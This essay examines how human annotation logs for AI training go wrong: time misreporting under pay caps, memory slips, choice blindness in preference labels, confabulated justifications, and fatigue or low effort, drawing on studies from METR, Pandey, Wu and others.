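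Workers may also under-report without a cap, if they think the company compares them with one another. In Glassdoor's *Get broke training your AI replacement* (2024), an anonymous reviewer of the platform DataAnnotation claims that most workers there deliberately under-report their time to appear faster, which makes honest workers look slow. One reviewer can't know what most workers do, but the incentive is plausible. A worker in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's report recalled a manager on Google projects telling raters to get their times down or lose their jobs.

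The union survey recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. It also did not measure how many hours went unrecorded, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### What two false times do

Suppose an annotator, R-0417, compares two emails in six minutes on a project that rejects anything submitted in under seven. To be safe, she waits until the ten-minute mark to submit. On another project, a colleague spends fourteen minutes on a harder comparison, but the software stops counting at eight. Both projects pay $18 per logged hour.

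| | R-0417, who waited | Her colleague, whose time was capped |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes worked | 6 | 14 |
| Minutes logged | 10 | 8 |
| Pay received | $3.00 | $2.40 |
| Pay for the time worked | $1.80 | $4.20 |
| Earnings per hour worked | $30.00 | $10.29 |
| Rule: reject below 7 minutes | Passes, but would fail on the true time | Passes either way |
| Rule: query above 12 minutes | Passes either way | Passes, but would be queried on the true time |

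Mechanical Turk usually pays a fixed sum per task, so R-0417's only gain from waiting there would be protection from rejection. If the fee were $1.80, her real rate would be $18 an hour, but the rate calculated from the log would be $10.80.

The two errors also make the item that took longer look easier. The colleague's comparison took more than twice as long as R-0417's, but its logged time is 20% shorter. A manager looking only at the average would notice little, because the logged times average nine minutes and the true times ten. If the client used the second project's log to review its eight-minute limit, it would find no task recorded as taking longer.

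Comparing a task's logged time with its expected time would help only if someone could predict the expected time accurately. Saito and colleagues trained a model to predict working time from 148 features of the task, the worker and the client. Its error was 75% or less for 69.6% of tasks. R-0417's padding added 67% to her true time, so it could easily be mistaken for ordinary prediction error.

### Making an honest time useful to the worker

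Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2016), in *Boomerang*, tried to give workers a reason to report time accurately. Boomerang is a reputation system for Daemo, a crowdwork platform built at Stanford, and its principle is that a false report should make the platform less useful to the person who gives it. For working time, the researchers added an optional timer and asked workers to correct its reading. Daemo then estimates how fast each worker is compared with the average and uses this to predict what other tasks would pay that worker:

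predicted hourly wage = 60 × fee / (average minutes × worker's speed factor)

If a $1 task takes ten minutes on average, a worker who needs 20% longer has a factor of 1.2, and Daemo shows her a wage of $5 an hour. If she reports only half her real time on every task, her factor falls to 0.6 and Daemo shows $10. She may then accept work that pays half what she expects.

The penalty for misreporting times is limited. If a worker halves all her times, every predicted wage doubles, which would mislead her about whether a task meets her minimum wage but not about which task pays best. Her false times can distort the estimates that other workers see, since Daemo can base an estimate on a single worker's report. An annotator who must take the next task in the queue gains nothing from a better wage forecast, while a pay cap or a speed ranking still gives her a reason to under-report.

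Gaikwad and colleagues built the timer as a prototype and did not test it. Their experiments covered two other parts of Boomerang. In one, 42 workers rated clients and then made ten private choices, each time picking the best of three clients. Ratings that determined which tasks the worker would see first predicted 5.6 of the ten choices, compared with 4.5 for ratings that had no consequences. In another, 12 clients decided whether to accept or reject finished work. Those who knew that workers would see their rejection rates made the correct decision 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. These results suggest that people report opinions more accurately when the answer affects them. But a worker who reports her time honestly may lose money, and the experiments did not involve that conflict.

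### How well people judge their own time and speed

Workers can misreport their times without meaning to mislead anyone. Huang and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Whiting and colleagues as finding that crowdworkers tend to overestimate their working time by 38%. Gaikwad and colleagues cite earlier research to support their claim that clients underestimate how long a task will take. A client and a worker can therefore disagree about a time limit without either of them lying. The 38% figure can't be used to correct all recorded times, because hours that a worker has trimmed to fit a cap are already too low.

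People also misjudge whether a tool makes them faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* is a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. According to the times recorded for each task, AI had increased it by 19%, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

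The recorded times were also self-reported, although the developers reported them task by task and recorded their screens as they worked. They may have known quite well how long each task took, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, and nobody did the same task both with and without it. An annotator who says that a chatbot halves her reading time makes the same kind of comparison.

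METR's February 2026 update, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported results with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. The slowdown in the first trial may therefore be specific to the tools of early 2025, but METR considered the new figures unreliable, partly because many developers had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Working time had also become harder to measure because some developers now ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime. Nothing in the update suggests that developers have become better at estimating their own speed.

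### Human time as a measure of AI

Errors in recorded working time also affect how researchers measure AI progress. METR rates a model by its time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The human times are used to label each task's length, so an error in one puts the task at the wrong point on the scale.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) uses 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the other 26. Measuring more would mean paying skilled people for days of work, and someone would still have to decide whether breaks such as lunch count as working time.

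If every human time were 38% too long, to borrow the crowdwork figure, every horizon would also be 38% too long, but the rate of progress would look the same. An error confined to the long tasks would distort the rate. Suppose models progress from a one-hour horizon to an eight-hour one in a year, doubling every four months. If the one-hour times are right and the eight-hour ones are 38% too long, the true horizon at the end of the year is 5.8 hours, and the doubling time is closer to five months. If the long estimates are too short, progress has been faster than it appears. The crowdwork findings don't indicate whether long estimates are more likely to be too long or too short, because workers overestimated the time taken by tasks they had done, clients underestimated the time taken by tasks they had set, and neither group was estimating a full day of skilled work.

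## How does memory put errors in the log?

A worker who estimates her hours in the evening can make an honest mistake because she is relying on memory. Annotators also have to remember what each category means while they label, and what they chose if a form then asks them to explain a choice. If they fill in a form later, they have to remember why they made the choice and what else happened during the session. Any of these memories can fail without the others, and they need different remedies. Keeping the definitions on screen may help an annotator who forgets what a category means, but it won't help her remember whether she took a break.

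### What a category means

*Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (Pandey, Purohit and colleagues, 2022) studies people who sort tweets sent during natural disasters so that a classifier can learn to pick out the useful ones. It uses a distinction between mistakes and slips from research on human error. An annotator makes a mistake when she has not learned the category correctly, perhaps because she has seen too few examples of it, and a slip when she knows the category but gives the wrong label anyway.

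After a long run of items in one category, that category's label comes to mind most easily, and the annotator may apply it to an item where it doesn't belong. A category that hasn't appeared for some time becomes harder to recall, so she may not think of it when it applies, even though she could still define it if asked.

Suppose R-0417 sorts chatbot answers into "fine", "rude", "false" and "private", the last being for answers that reveal someone's personal details. The correct labels for her next twelve answers are:

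private, fine, private, fine, false, fine, fine, rude, fine, fine, fine, private

When an annotator reaches the third answer, she has seen a "private" one only two places earlier. The twelfth comes nine places after the last "private" one and directly after three "fine" ones, so she is more likely to slip there. If the twelfth is a polite, accurate reply that includes a neighbour's phone number, she may check the tone and the facts and click "fine", even though she knows that phone numbers count as personal details. The error would be a mistake rather than a slip if she wrongly believed that they don't count.

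The log entry is the same whether the annotator has a mistaken belief about phone numbers or makes a slip, but the remedy differs. More training could correct the belief. Pandey and colleagues think it is unlikely to prevent slips, because the annotator already has the knowledge she needs.

### How the risk grows with the gap

To model slips, Pandey and colleagues start from the forgetting curve, a classic finding in psychology that people lose newly learned material quickly at first and then more slowly. They assume that memory for a category fades in proportion to e^(−t), where t is the time since the annotator last saw an example. For the chance of a wrong label, they use an S-shaped curve:

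chance of error = γ / (1 + e^(−αt + λ))

Here α sets how fast errors rise as the gap grows, a larger λ makes the curve start lower, and γ is the ceiling that the error rate approaches. They chose one set of values for annotators who forget slowly (α = 0.0434, λ = 0.9025, γ = 0.75), which they estimated from their crowdsourcing experiment, and another for annotators who forget fast (α = 0.03, λ = 1, γ = 1). If t counts items, the formula gives these chances of mislabelling a "private" answer:

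| Items since the last "private" answer | Slow forgetting | Fast forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 28% |
| 9 | 28% | 33% |
| 30 | 45% | 48% |
| 100 | 73% | 88% |

R-0417's risk rises only from 23% to 28% between her third and twelfth answers, and doubling it takes a much longer gap. Even with no gap, the two curves give error rates of 22% and 27%, which forgetting can't explain. The slow curve levels off at 75%, the error rate of someone who picks one of four labels at random. The fast curve approaches 100%, so an annotator who followed it would eventually do worse than random guessing.

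### The laboratory and crowdsourcing tests

The laboratory study had three participants, all graduate research assistants who had worked with social media data for more than six months. Each labelled the same 800 tweets about Hurricane Harvey as infrastructure damage, rescue and donations, affected individuals, or not relevant. The researchers inserted one to four irrelevant tweets between the relevant ones, and participants could not go back to change an answer. For each tweet, the researchers compared the number of participants who chose the expected label with the number of steps since the tweet's category had last appeared.

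Participants were most accurate when a tweet's category had just appeared. Their accuracy fell as the gap since its last appearance grew, and at the longest gaps none of the three chose the expected label. Pandey and colleagues take this as support for exponential forgetting, but they concede that few tweets had long gaps. Those tweets also came from rare categories, which may be harder to recognise whatever the gap. Some of the expected labels may have been wrong, since they came from earlier crowdworkers and the researchers accepted any label with an agreement score above 65%. Two of the participants agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.82, but the third had kappas of only 0.48 and 0.46 with them.

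The crowdsourcing experiment controlled the order of tweets more tightly. Workers on the platform Figure Eight saw examples of each category and then labelled a short sequence of tweets for $0.15. Each sequence contained three tweets about affected individuals, the rarest category in the data. One sequence spaced these target tweets unevenly to provoke slips, and the other spaced them evenly to test whether workers learned the category as they went along. The researchers rotated the three target tweets through the three positions so that one hard tweet could not distort the result for a single position. After they removed repeat participants, 44 responses remained for the uneven sequence and 38 for the even one.

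| Sequence | Places of the three target tweets | Share of workers who mislabelled each |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven gaps | 4th, 6th, 22nd | 32%, 18%, 48% |
| Even gaps | 9th, 13th, 17th | 13%, 25%, 18% |

(The paper gives the length of both sequences as 20 tweets, but the uneven one has 22 labels as printed.)

The 48% error rate after the long gap fits the theory of slips and differs significantly from the rates at the two earlier positions (p = 0.03). But the long gap came at the end, so boredom or fatigue could also have raised the error rate. The even sequence partly tests this, because its last target tweet also came late, in 17th place, and only 18% of workers got it wrong. That suggests the gap mattered more than the position, provided the target tweets in the two sequences were about equally hard.

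However, workers who waited longer for their first target were less likely to get it wrong, which is the opposite of what should happen if a category simply became harder to retrieve with time since the last example. On the even sequence, workers labelled eight tweets before their first target and 13% got it wrong, compared with 32% of workers on the uneven sequence, who had labelled only three. The fitted formula also describes the uneven sequence poorly. It predicts error rates of 23% and 34% for gaps of 2 and 16 items, but the actual rates were 18% and 48%.

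The experiment found no clear sign of learning. Errors on the even sequence did not fall steadily, and the test for a difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Even that result may overstate the evidence for learning. As the paper describes it, the test counted a worker as wrong on the first two target tweets if she missed either one. That gives her two chances to fail early on and only one later, so she can appear to improve when she hasn't. On the uneven sequence, the same method would have made the rise in errors harder to detect, so it can't explain the 48%.

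### Changing the order to prevent slips

If long gaps cause slips, a developer could reorder the queue to shorten them. Pandey and colleagues designed an algorithm for this, to be used where a classifier learns from people's labels as new tweets arrive. It works in rounds:

1. The classifier guesses the category of each tweet in a new batch.
2. The algorithm keeps the tweets that the classifier is unsure about, with a confidence between 30% and 70%.
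3. It drops any that the classifier assigns to one temporarily excluded category and sends the rest to the annotator.
4. The classifier retrains on the new labels, and the algorithm chooses which category to exclude in the next round.

To make that choice, the algorithm multiplies two scores for each category and excludes the category with the highest product. One score measures how many errors the classifier makes on recent tweets after it trains on examples of that category. The other is e^(−ΔT), where ΔT is the gap between the category's last two appearances. This score is 0.37 for a gap of one item and 0.007 for a gap of five. A category that keeps appearing is therefore far more likely to drop out of the next round. After a long run of "fine" answers in R-0417's queue, the algorithm would hold back other items that look fine, and she would reach the next "private" one sooner.

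The published tests of this schedule used a simulated annotator rather than a person. It was a program that had the correct labels and gave wrong ones at the rates set by the formula. On data from three hurricanes, a classifier trained with the schedule outperformed classifiers trained on randomly chosen tweets or on all the tweets they classified with low confidence. When the simulated annotator made no errors, the three methods performed about equally well.

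The simulation shows that the schedule helps if people forget in the way the formula assumes, but it can't show that people actually forget that way. The schedule could also fail where it matters most, because it relies on the classifier's guesses. If the classifier labels the polite reply with the phone number "fine", the algorithm may hold it back with the other "fine" replies, and no human will see it. Pandey and colleagues also recommend reminding annotators of the categories frequently and suggest limiting the number of categories in use. These simpler measures would avoid the problem, but the researchers did not test either one.

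### What the annotator chose

An annotator can know her categories perfectly and still lose track of which one she chose. This matters when a project asks for a written reason after the click. If the form displays the recorded choice, she has a chance to catch a wrong click or a software fault. But experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice getting something other than what one chose, suggest that readers of the log can't safely assume she would catch it.

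Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported the original experiment in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they reported later raised the figure to at most 26%. Participants who could look for as long as they liked noticed more swaps, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

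Raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between participants' explanations when they were holding the photograph they had chosen and when they were holding a substitute. Some participants praised a feature that only the substituted face had. Others described the face they had originally picked. One participant said she had chosen a woman for her smile, but the woman in the photograph she was holding looked solemn.

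*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this experiment to comparisons of chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. For ten of the pairs, participants then saw one answer on a new page, labeled as their choice, and were asked to justify choosing it. In four of those ten cases, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

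Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none. The 200 justifications broke down as follows:

| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the answer they had selected | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details from the answer they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the substituted answer | 42 | 21.0% |
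| Only general praise that could fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed a different answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun. The participant justified the choice by praising this second answer as specific and accurate.

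Psychologists call a sincere but false explanation like this confabulation. In an annotation log, it would count as misrecording, but a justification from someone who noticed the swap and played along would be deliberate misreporting.

### What 91% unnoticed means for a real log

Participants in Wu's study let 91% of swaps pass after the researcher deliberately showed them the wrong answer. This figure doesn't measure how often real platforms record the wrong answer. If a platform never did, its log would contain no errors of this kind, even if its annotators would miss every swap.

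Suppose instead that misclicks and software faults make 100 of 10,000 labels wrong, and that the next page always shows the recorded answer and asks for a reason. At Wu's rate, annotators would report 9 of the errors, leaving 91 wrong labels, or about 0.9% of the log.

A second person could find more errors by reading the written reasons. In Wu's experiment, 34.5% of justifications described the answer the participant had originally chosen, and so contradicted the answer on the page. If the same held for the 100 errors, a careful reader could spot about 34 more. The other 57 would have reasons that fit the recorded answer or are too vague to tell. Even if no correct entry looked contradictory, a label that passed this check would still have a 0.6% chance of being wrong, compared with 1% before anyone read the reasons. A justification that fits the label is therefore only weak evidence that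 the log is right. Wu did not report how often justifications for unswapped answers would also seem contradictory to readers, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

The software fault in the boiler example, which swapped the answers on screen but not in the log, would produce a different pattern. If the next page displayed the answer R-0417 had picked, she would see nothing wrong. The reason she gave would accurately describe that answer but contradict the saved label, so only someone who compared the two could find the error.

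The experiment's design also made swaps hard to notice. The justification page showed one answer, without its "A" or "B" label or the rejected answer beside it. As Wu acknowledges, professional platforms often keep both answers in view. An annotator who can see both might recognise the one she picked, or at least reread them and realise she prefers the other. The experiment also required a written justification, which may have made participants look more closely or just pushed them to write something. Each feature's effect would need a separate test.

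The choices may also have been hard to remember. Participants preferred the answer marked as better in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, little better than chance. Wu suggests that a substantial share of preference labels may be unstable. The figure is consistent with many participants having weak preferences or reading quickly, but it measures agreement with other people, and someone can disagree with others and still have firm preferences. People seem to notice more changes when they have stronger views. Wu cites a study of moral attitudes in which participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their answers. A doctor who rejects a dangerous dosage may be more likely to notice a swap than a crowdworker choosing between two bland replies.

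The sample was small, and the published margin of error for unnoticed swaps, 86.2% to 94.2%, is probably too narrow. It matches what 200 independent trials would give, but each participant contributed four, and a suspicious participant is likely to catch more than one swap. AI models also did the initial coding of the justifications. They counted a swap as noticed only if the participant said outright that it was the wrong answer, so complaining that the displayed answer was poor did not count.

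Some participants may have noticed swaps and kept quiet. Nine never objected to a swap but described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end. They may have noticed at the time, or the questionnaire may have made them suspicious afterwards. Another eleven objected at least once, so twenty participants (40%) showed some awareness. The other thirty saw 120 of the 200 swaps. Even if the twenty had noticed every swap they saw, there would be no sign that anyone noticed the other 60%.

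Earlier work also suggests that the main explanation is not that people notice the swap and stay silent. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the face experiment had confirmed that people were not just afraid to speak up. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, later studies found that many people miss swaps even when researchers account for attention, engagement and social effects. However, Wu cites a 2025 pupil-size study suggesting that some people register a swap without reporting it.

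Wu argues that whether an annotator notices an error doesn't matter for training if they say nothing, because the same wrong label remains either way. This is right if the label is already wrong, but the remedy depends on whether they notice. A button marked "This is not what I chose" could help people who notice but don't want to make a fuss, while those who don't notice would need to see both answers again.

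### Why the annotator chose it

An annotator may remember exactly what she chose and still be wrong about why. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

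Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them. In an experiment by Nisbett and a colleague, participants read a job applicant's file and rated how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed and how much they liked her. They then said how much details such as her looks or a spilled cup of coffee had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such details would have. Their guesses closely matched the participants' reports, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match). Both groups were almost exactly right about the effects on ratings of intelligence, but the participants' reports about the other three ratings bore little relation to the real effects.

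The reason in R-0417's log entry, "B gives the date the heating failed; A leaves it out", may not be why the annotator chose B. It is a sensible reason to prefer B, but anyone who read the two emails could have written it, and she might have picked B because it was longer or on the right-hand side of the screen. A developer who wants to know whether position matters will learn more by randomising the order of answers and comparing the choices than by asking annotators.

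The evidence does not show that people are always wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson say they deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and they concede that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises their review as selective and argues that their own data could reflect participants' responses to the demands of the experiment. Choice blindness experiments meet part of this objection, because they can show that a particular person gave a reason that could not have been behind her choice. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues present the method as a way to continue this research.

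### Forms filled in later

The shoppers gave their reasons within moments of choosing, so forgetting can't account for their errors. Nisbett and Wilson expect errors to increase with delay. Soon after a choice, a person usually still knows what was in front of her and may correctly identify what influenced her. Later, she may have forgotten it, or may remember something that wasn't there, and she will cite whatever usually explains such choices. Their theory therefore predicts that explanations become more stereotyped as time passes, but they did not test this.

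Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, measured how much of their thinking people leave out when they report it after a very short delay. They gave 24 students anagrams, mental addition, choices between two gambles, and visual pattern puzzles. The students described their thoughts either while they worked or immediately afterwards. When students reported afterwards with only their answer in view, they made 25% fewer statements about addition and 74% fewer about the pattern puzzles than when they thought aloud.

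Showing the students the problem again restored some of the detail, but they may not have remembered all of it. For addition, the later reports contained an average of 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 when students thought aloud. A student who sees the numbers again can redo the sum and describe the steps as if she remembered them. Similarly, an annotator who writes her reasons with both emails in front of her can compare them again. She may produce a better argument for B than the one she had when she clicked, and it will be logged as the reason for her choice.

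Asking annotators to explain themselves while they work would reduce forgetting, but it could change how they do the work. Thinking aloud raised the students' accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on addition by 14. It also slowed them on every task, by 7% to 44%. A project that started asking for spoken reasons halfway through could therefore change the labels as well as the explanations.

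These experiments did not involve annotators, and the students in Russo and colleagues' study began their reports as soon as they finished each problem, so the results can't show how much accuracy an annotator loses by the end of a shift or a week. The risk is easiest to see with routine events. Suppose a project asks R-0417 on Friday whether she looked up any outside information for Tuesday's boiler emails. She was in a hurry on Tuesday and didn't, but she usually checks tenancy rules, so she honestly ticks "yes", reporting her habit instead of what she did that day.

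A form that appears right after each item would leave her less to reconstruct, but it would add to her work and interrupt her more often. Software could record some facts without relying on her memory, such as the order of the items, which side of the screen each answer appeared on, and any later change to a label. It could not record why she preferred B, so the developer still depends on her explanation for that, and the time she wrote it is worth storing next to the time of the choice.

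## What do low effort and fatigue do to the labels?

An annotator who remembers every category and every choice can still label badly because she isn't attentive enough. She may have decided to give the task less care than it needs (low effort), or she may have worked so long that she can no longer concentrate (fatigue). Better pay or closer checking should reduce low effort, but rest won't help an annotator who never intended to read carefully. Rest should reduce fatigue, though, while better pay can do only so much for an annotator who is already tired.

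Low effort and fatigue overlap in practice. A tired annotator finds careful reading harder, so she may choose to do less of it. The prospect of a bonus may help her keep working for another half hour.

### Doing just enough

Survey researchers call it satisficing when people give an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Jon Krosnick set out the standard account in a 1991 article on survey responses. Answering carefully takes four steps: understanding the question, searching memory for relevant information, forming a judgment, and fitting it to the options on the form. Some people rush all four steps, while others skip the search and the judgment and pick something that looks reasonable. Krosnick argued that satisficing is more likely when the task is harder and when the person is less able or less motivated.

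A satisficer may take the first acceptable option in a list, give everything the same rating, or choose the middle of the scale. The HelpSteer3 scale has no midpoint, so the nearest equivalent would be clicking "slightly better" on every pair. Because items vary in difficulty, R-0417 might compare two short boiler emails properly and then skim two long answers about tenancy law. Her errors would cluster on the hard items, where careful annotators also disagree.

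Annotators repeat a task for weeks and can lose the work if they do it badly, unlike survey respondents, who usually answer once and lose nothing by answering badly. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) describes other researchers' view that crowdworkers satisfice by learning what the client will accept and doing the minimum to meet it.

### Attention over a long session

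The classic evidence on fatigue comes from studies of people watching for rare events. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They also got worse after half an hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It would make an annotator who screens chatbot answers for leaked personal details miss more leaks as the session goes on, even if the leaks kept appearing at the same intervals. The slips that Pandey and colleagues studied depend instead on the gap since the last example.

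According to *Fatigue in radiology*, many of the psychological studies tested novices on tasks lasting up to an hour. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same decline in real work, using data from a trial in the English screening programme in which 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women. The experts' cancer detection rate did not change as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, because they raised fewer false alarms. They also got faster, from 74 seconds per woman to 55.

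In one arm of the trial, two experts read the same images in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women for further tests as they went on. Easier cases at the end of the session therefore can't explain the drop. But the experts chose when to rest, so the trial doesn't show what happens to people who have to keep going.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts became more reluctant to recall a woman, without getting any better or worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of discrimination:

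d′ = z(share of targets caught) − z(share of non-targets wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose an annotator starts the day catching 90% of the answers that leak personal details and wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Her d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56. If she later catches 80% and wrongly flags 4.3%, her d′ is still 2.56, and she has only become more reluctant to flag. If she catches 80% but still wrongly flags 10%, her d′ has fallen to 2.12, and she has become worse at telling answers that leak personal details from those that don't.

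Overall accuracy can hide this change. If 1% of answers leak personal details, the more reluctant annotator's accuracy rises from 90% to about 96%, even though she misses twice as many leaks. A Norwegian study cited by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found a mild version of this change in real screening, where radiologists' false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and the number of cancers they detected fell by 5%.

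Low effort and fatigue can leave similar patterns in a log, so their timing matters:

| Pattern | If the cause is low effort | If the cause is fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Long runs of one label | Can appear from the first items | Grow during a session and shrink after rest |
| First acceptable or middle option | More common on hard items and when nobody checks | More common late in a session |
| Time per item | Short | Longer if reactions slow, shorter if the annotator cuts corners to cope |
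| Missed rare cases | Can occur throughout | Increase with time on task |

### Three annotators over ten weeks

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that recorded a decline in unusual detail. The project was on Setswana, a language spoken mainly in South Africa and Botswana. Three undergraduates who were native speakers labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate, and the project paid them by the hour. After training on 65 tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. None of them could see the others' labels, and the software recorded the time of every label.

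Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa assumes that chance would produce each label equally often. With five labels, these values mean that two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. The steepest drop was between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). The kappa for the whole dataset, 0.76, counts as "excellent" by convention and does not show the decline.

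The researchers also checked whether annotators went on autopilot, clicking the same label repeatedly without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last two batches. The growth was clear for two annotators and weaker for the third. The same two annotators also had more runs of five or more from the fifth batch onward, just as agreement dropped.

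These runs are still short. If a careful annotator labels tweets in random order, the expected average run is

1 / (1 − Σp²)

where p is each label's share of the tweets and Σ means adding up the squares. The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6. A batch that was 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral would give 1.85 with no autopilot at all. A change in the tweets, or in where an annotator drew the line between negative and neutral, could therefore explain much of the growth. The researchers did not compare the runs with this baseline. Negative against neutral was by far the most common disagreement, with 1,448 cases.

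Speed did not predict disagreement. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but most of the gain came early, while agreement was still high. Annotators had also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the ones they agreed about. The best predictor was how close together the three annotators had labelled a tweet:

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
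|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and read borderline cases similarly. They recommend giving everyone the same short window, such as 48 hours, to finish a batch. But the time gaps also grew over the project, from an average of under a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the last, so the table partly compares early work with late work. The later batches overlapped with coursework deadlines and exam preparation.

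The 901 tweets at the top of the table are suspicious for another reason. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, three people can label the same tweet within a minute only if they are a few tweets apart in the queue. They were probably working in the same sittings, and the software could not have recorded any conversation between them. If they sometimes compared answers aloud, early agreement was higher than it would have been if they had worked independently, and it later fell partly because they stopped comparing.

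Fatigue in the strict sense of tiredness does not fit the timing well, because agreement kept falling in later batches even though the annotators split the work into more sessions with longer rests. Loss of interest or a gradual change in how each student applied the categories seems more likely, though the project did not deliberately vary rest or pay. The items also had no known right answers, so lower agreement does not show how many labels were wrong.

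### Does the decline appear in larger groups?

Hata and colleagues found much more stability in three image-labelling projects on Mechanical Turk. Thousands of workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' questions and answers. The researchers followed those who completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours or more, and judged their accuracy by other workers' majority votes.

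| Task | Workers with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The workers' image descriptions became slightly more repetitive. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 82.4% to 78.4%, which could mean less effort or just a settled style.

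This is good evidence against a general decline over weeks, but weaker evidence against fatigue at the end of a long day. The researchers measured each worker's progress from their first task to their last, so a single point on the curve can combine early and late parts of many sessions. The workers also had high approval ratings, generous time limits and the freedom to stop, so those who got tired or bored could leave before completing 100 tasks. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller group with timed shifts and found that disagreement with the majority first fell and then rose as people worked continuously.

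Projects that schedule breaks for annotators rarely test whether the breaks improve the labels. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a dataset of 3,000 memes in Bangla, annotators worked in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes and then had to rest for 10 to 15 minutes. The project also capped the daily load at about 40 to 50 memes, because annotators had reported that past that point they became less attentive and found sarcasm and offensiveness harder to judge. Everyone followed the same schedule, so the results can't show whether it helped.

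An airport study cited by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of letting people choose their own breaks. Baggage screeners either worked for their usual 20 minutes or could continue for up to an hour and rest when they wanted. The two groups found the same share of simulated threats. Like the mammogram study, this suggests that people who control their own breaks can work longer than the laboratory results imply.

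### Does higher pay buy better labels?

If low effort is the problem, money or the threat of rejection should improve the work. Hata and colleagues tested the threat of rejection by randomly assigning 1,134 workers a higher or lower standard for accepted work and varying how clearly they could see it. Workers who already met their standard carried on as before, whether it was high or low, and those who fell below it tended to leave rather than improve.

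A stricter standard can raise average accuracy without making anyone more careful. If half the workers are 95% accurate and half are 80% accurate, the average is 87.5%. If the less accurate half leaves, the average rises to 95%, and a client could easily mistake the increase for greater effort.

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) varied pay in two Mechanical Turk experiments. Workers did more tasks when the pay was higher, but they did not do them better. Better-paid workers also believed their work was worth more, so the extra money may not have felt like a reason to try harder.

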